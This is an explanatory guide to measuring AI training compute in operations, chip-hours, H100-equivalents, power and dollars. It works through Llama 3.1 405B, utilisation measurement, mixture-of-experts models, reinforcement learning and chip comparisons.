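# Measuring AI training compute in dollars, hardware and time

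## The units: operations, chips, hours, power and dollars

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an AI model. Researchers use it as a rough measure of how big a project the model was, companies budget for it, and some laws impose duties based on it. The same training run can be reported in operations, chips multiplied by hours, megawatts or dollars. Converting between these units requires assumptions, which people who quote the figures often leave out.

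A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The computer runs a stretch of text through the model to predict what comes next (the forward pass). It compares the prediction with the actual text, then works back through the model to find how each parameter should change to reduce the error (the backward pass). Then it adjusts the parameters and moves to the next stretch. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so it can be measured by counting those operations.

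### Operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one multiplication or one addition. A whole training run takes so many that people write the total in powers of ten. For example, 1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

The basic arithmetic is in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and chips. In most network designs a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because at each layer the computer has to work out both how the parameters should change and what error to hand back to the layer before. Two plus four makes six operations per parameter per token. Training a model of 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens therefore takes about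 6 × 4e11 × 1.3e13, or 3.1e25 FLOP. (Some designs send each token through only part of the model, and then only that part counts.)

FLOP is an amount of computation and FLOP/s is a speed, but many writers use "FLOPS" for either. Conventions for counting operations also differ. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, which some measuring software counts as one operation, while chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two. Mixing these conventions introduces a factor-of-two error on top of the estimate's other uncertainties.

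### Chips, hours and peak speed

A chip-hour is one hour of one AI chip's time, whether the chip is computing or idle. The chip may be a GPU (a graphics processor, the most common type), one of Google's TPUs or something similar. Chip-hours are easy to log and bill, but the number means little without the name of the chip, because this year's chips can do far more arithmetic in an hour than chips from ten years ago.

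Converting chip time to operations requires the chip's peak speed, the maximum on its specification sheet. The peak depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits mean coarser numbers and more speed. The usual reference chip is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. Its datasheet lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures hold only with "sparsity", a shortcut for networks in which a regular pattern of the parameters is zero. Epoch AI regards sparsity as irrelevant to training. Without it the speeds are half as high, so the peak for ordinary 16-bit training is about 1e15 FLOP/s. Across the four combinations of format and sparsity, the highest peak is four times the lowest.

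No large cluster runs at its peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Utilisation, often called model FLOP utilisation (MFU), is the share of the peak that goes into the operations the training requires. It ranged from about 25 to 62 per cent in the large runs for which Epoch AI collected figures.

The H100-equivalent is a unit for adding up different chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed without sparsity by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent, according to You, Somala and Edelman (2025) in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. These ratios compare speeds on paper, so equal H100-equivalents do not guarantee equal performance in use.

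### Power

Companies often describe a data centre by its power in megawatts, which can mean at least three things: the chips' combined rating, the IT power drawn by all the servers and network equipment, or the power drawn by the whole site, including cooling and other building loads. An H100 is rated at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them are rated at 7 megawatts in total. IT power is higher than the power of the chips alone, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole site draws roughly twice the chips' combined rating, or about 14 megawatts in this case. An estimator who mistakes the site's total for the chips' rating will overestimate the number of chips by a factor of about two.

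### Stocks and flows

Chips owned and megawatts installed are stocks, measured at one moment. Chip-hours, operations, megawatt-hours and dollars spent in a year are flows, which build up over time. Working out how much computing took place from a stock requires knowing how long the hardware ran. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform 1e24 operations in about three days and 1e26 in nine or ten months.

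Counts of the world's AI chips are ambiguous because some chips have been sold but are not yet running. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were in operation, assuming that installation takes three months. The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives world capacity as 17.1 million. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also rent much of their capacity from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the computing that developers use separately from what they own.

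### The chain, with an example

Dollars, chip-hours and operations form a chain with two links:

dollars ÷ price per chip-hour = chip-hours

chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed × utilisation = operations

Converting between dollars and chip-hours requires a price per chip-hour. Converting between chip-hours and operations requires the utilisation and the chip's peak speed in the number format used. Both conversions work in either direction, and errors in these inputs multiply.

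A hypothetical company that trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 10,000 × 90 × 24, or 21.6 million, chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $54 million. If each chip has a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s and utilisation is 40%, the run performs 21.6 million × 3,600 × 1e15 × 0.4, or about 3.1e25 FLOP. This is the same total as for the 400-billion-parameter model above, so someone who knew only the model's size and the amount of training data could also calculate it.

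The price is realistic. On 17 November 2026, Spheron, a cloud provider, listed the H100 at $2.65 an hour on demand and $2.20 for interruptible "spot" capacity, which would make the bill $57 million or $48 million. Mistakes in converting chip-hours to operations can cause larger errors. At 30% utilisation, the total falls to 2.3e25 FLOP. Using the largest number on the datasheet, which is for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity, gives 1.2e26 FLOP for the same chips and the same three months.

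A count of chips is also a poor stand-in for a count of operations, because chip speed and run length change too. Epoch AI looked at 63 frontier models from 2018 onwards, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Training compute grew about 4.2 times a year, while the number of chips per run grew only about 1.7 times a year. Chips also became 1.4 times faster each year, and runs became 1.5 times longer.

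### What "cost" can mean

The $54 million is a rental cost, calculated by multiplying chip-hours by a cloud price. An outsider would pay that much to repeat the run if there were no failures.

If the company bought its chips, it can report either of two further figures. The acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the cluster. You et al. put the price of an H100 at more than $20,000, so 10,000 of them cost over $200 million, not counting servers, networking and a building. The amortised cost is the value the hardware loses during the run, plus energy. If the chips cost $20,000 each and lose their value evenly over four years, the 10,000 chips lose about $12 million in value over a 90-day run. A reporter could therefore correctly write either that the model cost $12 million in hardware or that it took $200 million of hardware.

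The gap between purchase cost and running cost is just as wide for whole sites. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate.

A compute commitment is money that a company has contracted to pay for future capacity. It can be far larger than what the company is spending now. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in 2026, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of that year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which cites the prospectus. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's figures. Its nine-month total was therefore nearly $19 billion, while its third-quarter run rate (the quarter's spending stated as an annual amount) was close to $40 billion. Its long-term purchase commitments and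 leases, mostly for computing, stood at $900.9 billion, with about half of that due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A headline about what Anthropic "is spending on compute" could refer to any of these figures.

Some commitments are also more binding than others. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which describes an earlier version of the prospectus with a lower total, reports that about 80% of the sum was either non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage. If Anthropic buys less from Google than it promised, it pays Google the difference. But a deal with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, was largely cancellable on 90 days' notice.

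| Measure | What it answers | What it hides | Who usually discloses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (FLOP) | How much arithmetic went into the model | Hardware, time, money, and how good the training method was | Few developers; outside researchers estimate the rest |
| Chip-hours | How much machine time the run took | Which chip, and how much of the time it was computing | Some developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) |
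| H100-equivalents | How much capacity a fleet has | Running time, utilisation, and whether the chips are switched on yet | Rarely the companies; analysts infer it from sales and prices |
| IT power | How large an installation is | Type of chip and what the chips are doing | Data-centre operators, who often give the whole site's power instead |
| Rental cost | What repeating the run on hired chips would cost | What the developer actually paid | Cloud companies publish prices; outsiders do the multiplication |
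| Amortised cost | How much hardware value and energy the run used up | The capital needed to start at all | Mostly outside researchers |
| Acquisition cost | What one must own to attempt the run | That the cluster goes on to do other work | Press reports and analysts, seldom itemised |
| Annual spending or run rate | How much a company pays for computing | How much of it went into any one model | Companies that publish accounts |
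| Compute commitment | How much future capacity a company has contracted for | When payment falls due and whether the company can cancel | Prospectuses and deal announcements |

### Who publishes the numbers

The practice of tabulating training compute across models took shape in 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which analysed well-known AI results since 2012. It measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, or a little under 1e20 operations. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by training time, peak speed per chip and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards in under a week, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave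 0.0058. (The invented run above comes to 360,000.) OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of two or three, but it could check most of its figures with the people who had built the systems.

Developers now disclose much less of the information outsiders need to estimate training compute. Stanford HAI notes that several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were released without parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times. Without these, neither of OpenAI's two methods works well. Epoch AI lists 33 models released up to mid-2025 that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, but it took the total directly from the developer's announcement for only one, Inflection-2. For many closed models, it estimated compute from test scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose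 compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0e24.

Developers are not becoming more open about training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found training compute among the most opaque topics. In 2024, several companies had disclosed their training operations and hardware to the index for the first time. One of them, AI21 Labs, reported 6.00e23 FLOP that year but gave no figure in 2025.

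Spending, by contrast, has become more public, at least at Anthropic, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish accounts. But the accounts combine all its computing costs, including those of serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* points out that the prospectus gives no split between types of chip and no figure in gigawatts. Anyone estimating training operations from the accounts has to supply the type of chip, its price and its utilisation, and guess how much of the spending went to training.

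## Converting chips and training time into operations

OpenAI's two methods from 2018, counting the model's operations and working them out from the hardware, are still standard. They share no inputs, so each can be used to check the other when a developer publishes enough information for both. Meta published enough for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the open-weight language models it released in July 2024, so it is a good model to practise on.

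### The counting method

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

People often shorten this to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Active parameters are those used to process a given token. In an ordinary ("dense") model like Llama, all parameters are active.

The six operations are three multiplications, each followed by an addition to a running total. Suppose a parameter w connects an input x to an output y. In the forward pass, the computer multiplies w by x. In the backward pass, it multiplies y's error by x to find how far w should move, and by w to find the error for the layer below.

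Updating w also takes a few operations, but the computer does this only once per batch of text, and Llama's batches held 16 million tokens for most of the run.

Llama has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13, or 3.8e25 FLOP. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports the same total, but this is weak confirmation because Meta probably used the same rule.

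The rule overestimates compute when many of the parameters aren't used in arithmetic. Language models store some parameters in a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and looking up an entry takes no multiplication. This matters for small models, where the table can hold a large share of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, counts the operations in the original 2017 transformer (the design behind today's language models) layer by layer and arrives at 7.0e18 FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6e18 FLOP, which is 37% too high. Over a quarter of its parameters were in look-up tables, compared with about 0.5% in Llama 405B.

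The rule underestimates the number of operations when a model trains on long stretches of text. Transformers have a step called attention, which compares each token with others in the same stretch. These comparisons multiply computed values by one another rather than by parameters, so 6ND doesn't count them. For stretches of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, Epoch AI's formula for attention layers adds about 8% to Llama's total. Nvidia's instructions for measuring training speed on the same model use 2.17e16 FLOP per stretch, which is 9% above 6ND. Near the end of training, Meta used stretches of up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the formula gives more operations for attention than for all the parameters.

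### The hardware method

training operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Developers often disclose only some of these inputs, so the estimator has to assume the rest. OpenAI wrote that it had trained ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip), but it did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, because a large company in 2020 would probably have used them. The V100's peak speed in that format is 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI also assumed a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25e14 × 0.3, or 8.1e21 FLOP.

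For this reason, Epoch AI prefers the counting method whenever it has enough information. It uses the hardware method for models whose size or training data the developer keeps secret, or whose design is so unusual that outsiders can't count the operations reliably.

Where both methods are possible, the best check is to divide the counted operations by the maximum the chips could have performed in that time. This gives the implied utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%. A figure above 60% or below 10% suggests that somebody used the wrong number format, left out some chip-hours or miscounted the parameters.

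### What utilisation measures

Google proposed model FLOP utilisation (MFU) in its 2022 paper on the PaLM language model. MFU is the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at its peak and did only the forward and backward passes. For Llama 405B, counting the operations used for attention, an H100 at its 16-bit peak could train on about 373 tokens per second. Meta reached 400 trillion operations per second per chip on 16,384 chips, or about 151 tokens per second per chip, so MFU was about 40% (Meta gives 41%).

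The definition of MFU leaves out recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and run the forward pass again when they need them. With full recomputation, the chips do about eight operations per parameter per token. MFU counts only six of these because the repeated work adds nothing to the training, so chips can be busy and still have a low MFU.

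This causes disagreements about what the right figure is. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers, describe an 8-billion-parameter image and video model with a reported MFU of 26%. Counters inside the chips showed 34%. When the engineers added recomputation to the formula, the reported figure rose to 33%. They treat the original 26% as an error, but it was correct by Google's definition, and it is the one to use in an estimate that should agree with 6ND. Using 34% would give the operations the chips performed, which is a different total. (The problem does not arise for most of Llama's training, because Meta managed without recomputation on stretches of 8,192 tokens.)

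Large language model training typically reaches 30–50% of the chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI. This is partly because chips wait for data, but even a chip that never waits falls short of its peak. An H100 has 132 processing units that each do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. But the chip slows its clock to limit heat and power. When Pedersen and colleagues kept an H100 busy with one large matrix multiplication, the clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, or 74% of the maximum. Meta found that its training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

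Adding chips tends to reduce utilisation too. Llama's MFU fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384 because Meta kept the batch size the same, which left each group of chips with less to process at a time. MFU fell to 38% on the longest sequences of text.

### Checking Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's model card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page in its model catalogue, gives the same figure. At the 16-bit peak, the chips could perform 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89e14 operations per second, or 1.1e26 operations, in that time. The counting method gave 3.8e25 operations, so the implied utilisation is about 35%, below the 38–43% that Meta reports.

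Part of the gap comes from attention operations, which MFU normally includes but 6ND omits. Using Nvidia's operation count raises the implied utilisation to about 38%.

Interruptions can explain the rest. All the chips work in step, so one failure may force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 466 interruptions, or about one every three hours. Of these, 47 were planned, and about 78% of the others had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Meta says more than 90% of the elapsed time still went into useful training. If MFU was 41% while the job was running, and it ran 90% of the time, utilisation over the whole period was 37%.

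The agreement between 37% and 38% is partly luck, because the chip-hours may cover more than the main run. The card lists them as the total time "required for training each model". Fine-tuning and evaluation used the same kind of infrastructure, but the card does not specify whether the hours include them. Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens of long text. If these were in addition to the 15.6 trillion, they add at least 5% to the operations. Outsiders can show that the published figures are consistent, but not how many hours each activity took.

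Multiplying 16,384 chips by 54 days gives 21.2 million chip-hours, less than 70% of the 30.84 million on the model card. The 54 days are only the period for which Meta counted interruptions, which it calls a "snapshot". Using 30.84 million chip-hours would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, and part of the training ran on half as many. Mistaking the 54 days for the full training time is hard to spot, because 3.8e25 operations in 21.2 million chip-hours implies a utilisation of 50%, which is high but believable.

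The same model card covers two smaller models, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens each. Their implied utilisation is much lower:

| Model | H100-hours | Operations by 6ND | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 7.2e23 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 6.3e24 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 3.8e25 | 35% |

Attention accounts for a larger share of operations in small models, but including it only raises the first two figures to about 18% and 29%. The smaller models may have run less efficiently, or their hours may include more work outside the main run. Either way, someone who estimated the 8B model's operations from its hours alone, assuming 40% utilisation, would get a figure almost three times too high.

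### Measuring utilisation inside the chip

Developers calculate MFU from a formula for the model's operations, so an error in the formula carries over into the MFU. Pedersen and colleagues developed a check that does not depend on the formula. Nvidia's chips record the share of clock cycles in which their matrix-multiplication units are active. Multiplying this by the actual clock speed as a share of the maximum gives an estimate of utilisation for any model. The team first tested the method on single matrix multiplications, for which they knew the right answer. Chips process matrices in blocks of fixed size and pad the last ones with zeros. After the team corrected for this, the estimates were within two percentage points of the right answer in at least 95% of tests for every chip and number format.

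The engineers then compared the counters with the reported MFU of 608 training jobs, which an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. Each job used between 8 and 5,888 chips. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for reported MFU and 25.0% for the counters, but the correlation across individual jobs was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78, the study's headline figure, after the engineers removed 82 jobs whose training software had miscounted the operations.

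Removing cases where two measures disagree usually raises their correlation, so 0.78 would mean little if the engineers had not found out why the measures disagreed. They found two errors, both involving mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts ("experts"). One of these models shrank its data from 2,048 numbers per token to 512 before passing it to the experts, but the software counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54%, which would have made the job one of the most efficient at the company. The counters showed 26%, and the corrected formula gave an MFU of 18%.

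The other error affected models that mix several types of layer. The software treated every layer as standard and reported 24.5% where the counters showed 15.6%. After the engineers corrected the formula, the software's figures for later runs of a similar model were within one percentage point of the counter readings. The two measures still differed by more than ten points in about a sixth of the remaining jobs, so the counters are more useful for finding large mistakes than for settling small differences.

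The low average matters more to an outside estimator than the correlation. Published MFU figures mostly come from flagship models, which companies have good reason to tune carefully. Nvidia's engineers consider 35–50% healthy, yet training on a group of the company's own clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks. Large jobs were not always better, and the nine that used 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. In one robotics run on 256 chips, somebody had left a debugging option on. Utilisation rose 2.5 times when the team removed it, but a report of chip-hours would not show the difference.

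### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 4e10 × 1e13, or 2.4e24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters would give 3.6e25 FLOP, which is 15 times too high.

Even with the right number of active parameters, details of the design can change the count by a large factor, as the two errors at Nvidia show. In one case, the company's own software overstated the operations about threefold, even though it had the full design to work from. An outsider has less information and should check the result against the hardware method if possible. Utilisation is also harder to guess for these models. It was about 18% in the examples that the engineers corrected, well below Epoch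 AI's typical range, but a few jobs at one company are not enough to establish what is normal.

### 8-bit training

Some developers now do part of the arithmetic in 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. This does not affect the counting method, because an operation counts as one operation in any format. The hardware method uses the chip's peak speed, which depends on the format. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit numbers. An H100 doing 400 trillion operations per second has a utilisation of about 40% relative to the 16-bit peak and 20% relative to the 8-bit peak. Both are correct, but an estimator who combines the 40% with the 8-bit peak will get twice the true number of operations.

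Most 8-bit runs also do some of their work in 16-bit. Pedersen and colleagues handle this by calculating an effective peak:

effective peak = total operations ÷ (operations in each format ÷ peak in that format, added up over the formats)

When a training run uses more than one number format, the chip's effective peak is the speed it would reach if it did each part of the work at that part's own peak. If half the operations are 8-bit and half are 16-bit, an H100's effective peak is about 1,320 trillion operations per second. The simple average of the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks, 1,484 trillion, is too high because the chip spends more of its time on the slower half.

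Nvidia tracked a training run on 6,144 of its newer GB200 chips. The run normally mixed 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers, but used only 16-bit numbers while engineers looked for faults. The number of operations per second stayed about the same, but MFU rose because it was calculated against the chips' 16-bit peak, which is lower. MFU can therefore rise without any increase in the work done, so an estimator should use a published MFU only with the peak that the developer used to calculate it.

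### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes after the main training on text. The model generates answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. So the chips are used to generate text as well as to train the model on it, and generating text uses their computing capacity inefficiently.

Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. But the model must produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip fetches the parameters from memory again and does very little arithmetic with each. When a model reads existing text, it can process many tokens at once and use each parameter many times per fetch. When Mozilla ran a compressed version of Llama 405B on a workstation, the model read 13 tokens per second but wrote only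 1.1. Reading and writing take about the same number of operations per token, so the machine did about a twelfth as much arithmetic per hour when writing. A workstation running one conversation is an extreme case, since a large cluster can write many answers at once and share each fetch among them.

The number of operations per chip-hour also depends heavily on software. Meta fine-tuned Llama with a related method, rejection sampling, in which the model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, a second model picked the best one, and Llama trained on the picked answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that better memory management more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling. The same answers then took less than half the chip-hours, with the same number of operations per token.

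This kind of training makes the two standard methods err in opposite directions. Applying 6ND to the text the model learns from leaves out the operations used to write that text. If the model writes 10 answers of equal length and trains on one, it performs 26 operations per parameter for each token it trains on (2 × 10 for writing and 6 for training). With 30 answers, the figure is 66. 6ND is then too low by a factor of 4 to 11, even without counting the scoring model. If the model instead trains once on everything it writes, the figure is 8.

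The hardware method gives too high a figure for this phase if the estimator assumes an ordinary utilisation. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a run spends 70% of its chip-hours writing, at 5% utilisation, and 30% learning, at 35%. Its overall utilisation is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 35%, or 14%, so an estimator who assumed 40% would overstate the operations nearly threefold. To avoid this error, estimators need developers to publish how the total GPU-hours divide between writing and learning, and how many tokens each involved. Without that information, it is safer to report the GPU-hours than to convert them. It also helps to keep this phase separate from the main run, as Epoch AI does by recording fine-tuning in its own column of its database.

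### How large the errors are

| Input | When the developer publishes it | When it is missing or misread |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Very small | Total used instead of active: 15 times too high in the example above |
| Training tokens | About 4% from rounding ("15 trillion" for 15.6 trillion) | No general limit; depends on what else is known |
| Six operations per parameter | 8% too low for Llama at 8,192 tokens | 37% too high for the 2017 transformer; 4 to 11 times too low with rejection sampling |
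| Chip-hours | Small, but the total may include other work | 31% too low if the 54 days stand for Llama's whole run |
| Peak speed | Small if the number format is known | Twofold between 8-bit and 16-bit; fourfold if sparsity is confused as well |
| Utilisation | A few percentage points, if the formula is right | About a third either way within the usual 30–50%; up to threefold for less efficient runs |

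When several inputs are uncertain and independent, the largest uncertainty mostly determines the combined one. If utilisation could be off by a factor of 1.3 and chip-hours by a factor of 1.1, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 1.32. The calculation takes the logarithm of each factor, adds the squares, takes the square root and converts the result back to a factor. If the number format is unknown, the chip's peak speed is one of two values, so two separate estimates are more informative than one in the middle.

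Epoch AI gives every entry in its database one of three labels, each standing for a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means the true figure should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate. An estimate qualifies if utilisation is the only thing Epoch AI had to assume. "Likely" means within a factor of 10. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained for one week on one V100, has this label because its developers did not say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and this alone could change the result fourfold. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, so the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The estimate for GPT-4 has this label because it depends on second-hand reports of what hardware OpenAI used and for how long.

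## Expressing different chips in one unit

The hardware method works for a cluster with one kind of chip. Large companies own or rent several kinds, so people usually convert them to H100-equivalents to add them up or compare companies.

### The calculation

H100-equivalents per chip = the chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 teraFLOP/s

Amazon's Trainium2 has a dense 8-bit peak of 1,299 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second), where "dense" means without the speedup from sparsity. The H100's peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, so one Trainium2 counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or 0.66, of an H100. A hundred thousand of them make about 66,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that each Trainium2 draws 871 watts of IT power, so together they need 87 megawatts, or about 1,330 watts per H100-equivalent.

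The table applies the same steps to other chips. The peak performance figures for the Nvidia and AMD chips come from *Chip Specifications*, a list kept by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The list leaves out other manufacturers. The power figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates.

| Chip | 16-bit peak ÷ H100's 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak ÷ H100's 8-bit peak (H100-equivalents) | 4-bit peak ÷ H100's 8-bit peak | IT power per H100-equivalent |
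|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no 4-bit mode | 1,450 W |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 0.66 | – | 1,330 W |
| Google TPUv7 | – | 2.3 | – | 990 W (average of Google's recent TPUs) |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.32 | no 4-bit mode | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 4.5 | – |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 6.8 | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 5.1 | 830 W |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 7.6 | 880 W |
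| AMD MI355X | 2.54 | 2.54 | 5.1 | – |

The last column helps convert a data centre's power into H100-equivalents. A hundred megawatts of IT power runs about 69,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, but 121,000 if they are GB200s.

A count of GPUs is also ambiguous if it doesn't name the chip. A company with 100,000 GPUs could have 100,000 H100-equivalents if they are H100s, or 253,000 if they are GB200s. A count of GB200s could refer to boards or to GPUs, because each board carries two GPUs, and the table gives the figure for one GPU. Chip counts can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the average chip also went from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to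 2.5.

### How the number format changes the ranking

Whether the unit uses 16-bit or 8-bit peaks makes almost no difference, at least for the Nvidia and AMD chips in the table. Each chip's peak speed is twice as high at 8 bits as at 16, so the ratios between chips stay the same.

The chips rank differently at 4 bits than at 8 bits. AMD's MI355X is marginally faster than Nvidia's GB300 at 8 bits, but the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. The B300 matches the B200's speed at 8 bits and is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the fourth column compares the newer chips' 4-bit speed with the H100's top speed.

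For the 4-bit part of a training run, such as the one Nvidia tracked on GB200s, a GB300 is worth up to 7.6 H100s on paper but counts as 2.5 in the standard unit. Comparing peaks in different formats can produce still larger ratios, even when both peaks are correct. Dividing the GB300's 4-bit peak by the H100's 16-bit peak gives 15.

MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that measures how long systems take to train specified models. In the latest round, Nvidia entered a system with 10,240 GPUs in GB300 machines, and Microsoft entered one with 10,240 GPUs in GB200 machines. The two systems are the same size by the 8-bit measure.

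### What peak speed leaves out

The H200 has the same peak computing speed as the H100, so the two count equally. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and reads from it 43% faster. The extra memory helps a great deal with generating text but not at all with some other work.

An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, or about 590 operations per byte read. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and an 8-bit parameter occupies one byte. The chip therefore has to generate tokens for about 295 conversations at once, using each parameter 295 times per read, before arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

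Long conversations put even more load on the memory. The chip keeps a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that the chip must read a conversation's whole cache to write each new token. When the chip handles more conversations at once, they share each fetch of the parameters, but each conversation adds its own cache to read and store.

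Memory used to improve more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) doubled about every four. But from the H100 to the GB300, peak 8-bit computing speed grew 2.5 times, bandwidth 2.4 times and memory size 3.5 times.

Links between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia's B200 and GB200 differ by only 11% in peak speed and have nearly the same memory. But B200s come in servers of eight, while Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 GB200s with links as fast as those inside a B200 server, so one model can run across all 72 and use their combined memory. When both serve text at 60 tokens per second per user, each GB200 produces almost three times as much text as a B200. At 130 tokens per second the advantage nearly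 disappears, because each system serves so few users at once that the work fits on eight chips.

Software updates can change a chip's performance while its specifications stay the same. According to a published summary of SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), software updates alone made H100s 57% faster at training a GPT-3-sized model during 2024. Patel and colleagues found that AMD nearly doubled the output of its MI355X on one model in under two months. AMD's software handled individual speed-up techniques well but did badly when they were combined, as they are at large AI companies. In 4-bit tests that combined them, the MI355X performed clearly worse than the B200, although the MI355X's 4-bit peak is 12% higher.

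The same summary of SemiAnalysis' training study reports that reliability problems and immature software kept developers from using GB200s for their largest training runs in mid-2025. Compute totals in that period still counted each GB200 as 2.5 H100s, even though it was worth less than one H100 for a large training run.

### Measured and nominal performance

Peak speed is only a rough guide to actual speed, even for ordinary training, where it should work best. In SemiAnalysis' tests at the end of 2024, the H100 reached 54% of its peak speed at 16 bits (534 teraFLOP/s) and 39.5% at 8 bits (782 teraFLOP/s). Halving the bits therefore made training 1.46 times as fast, although it doubled the peak speed.

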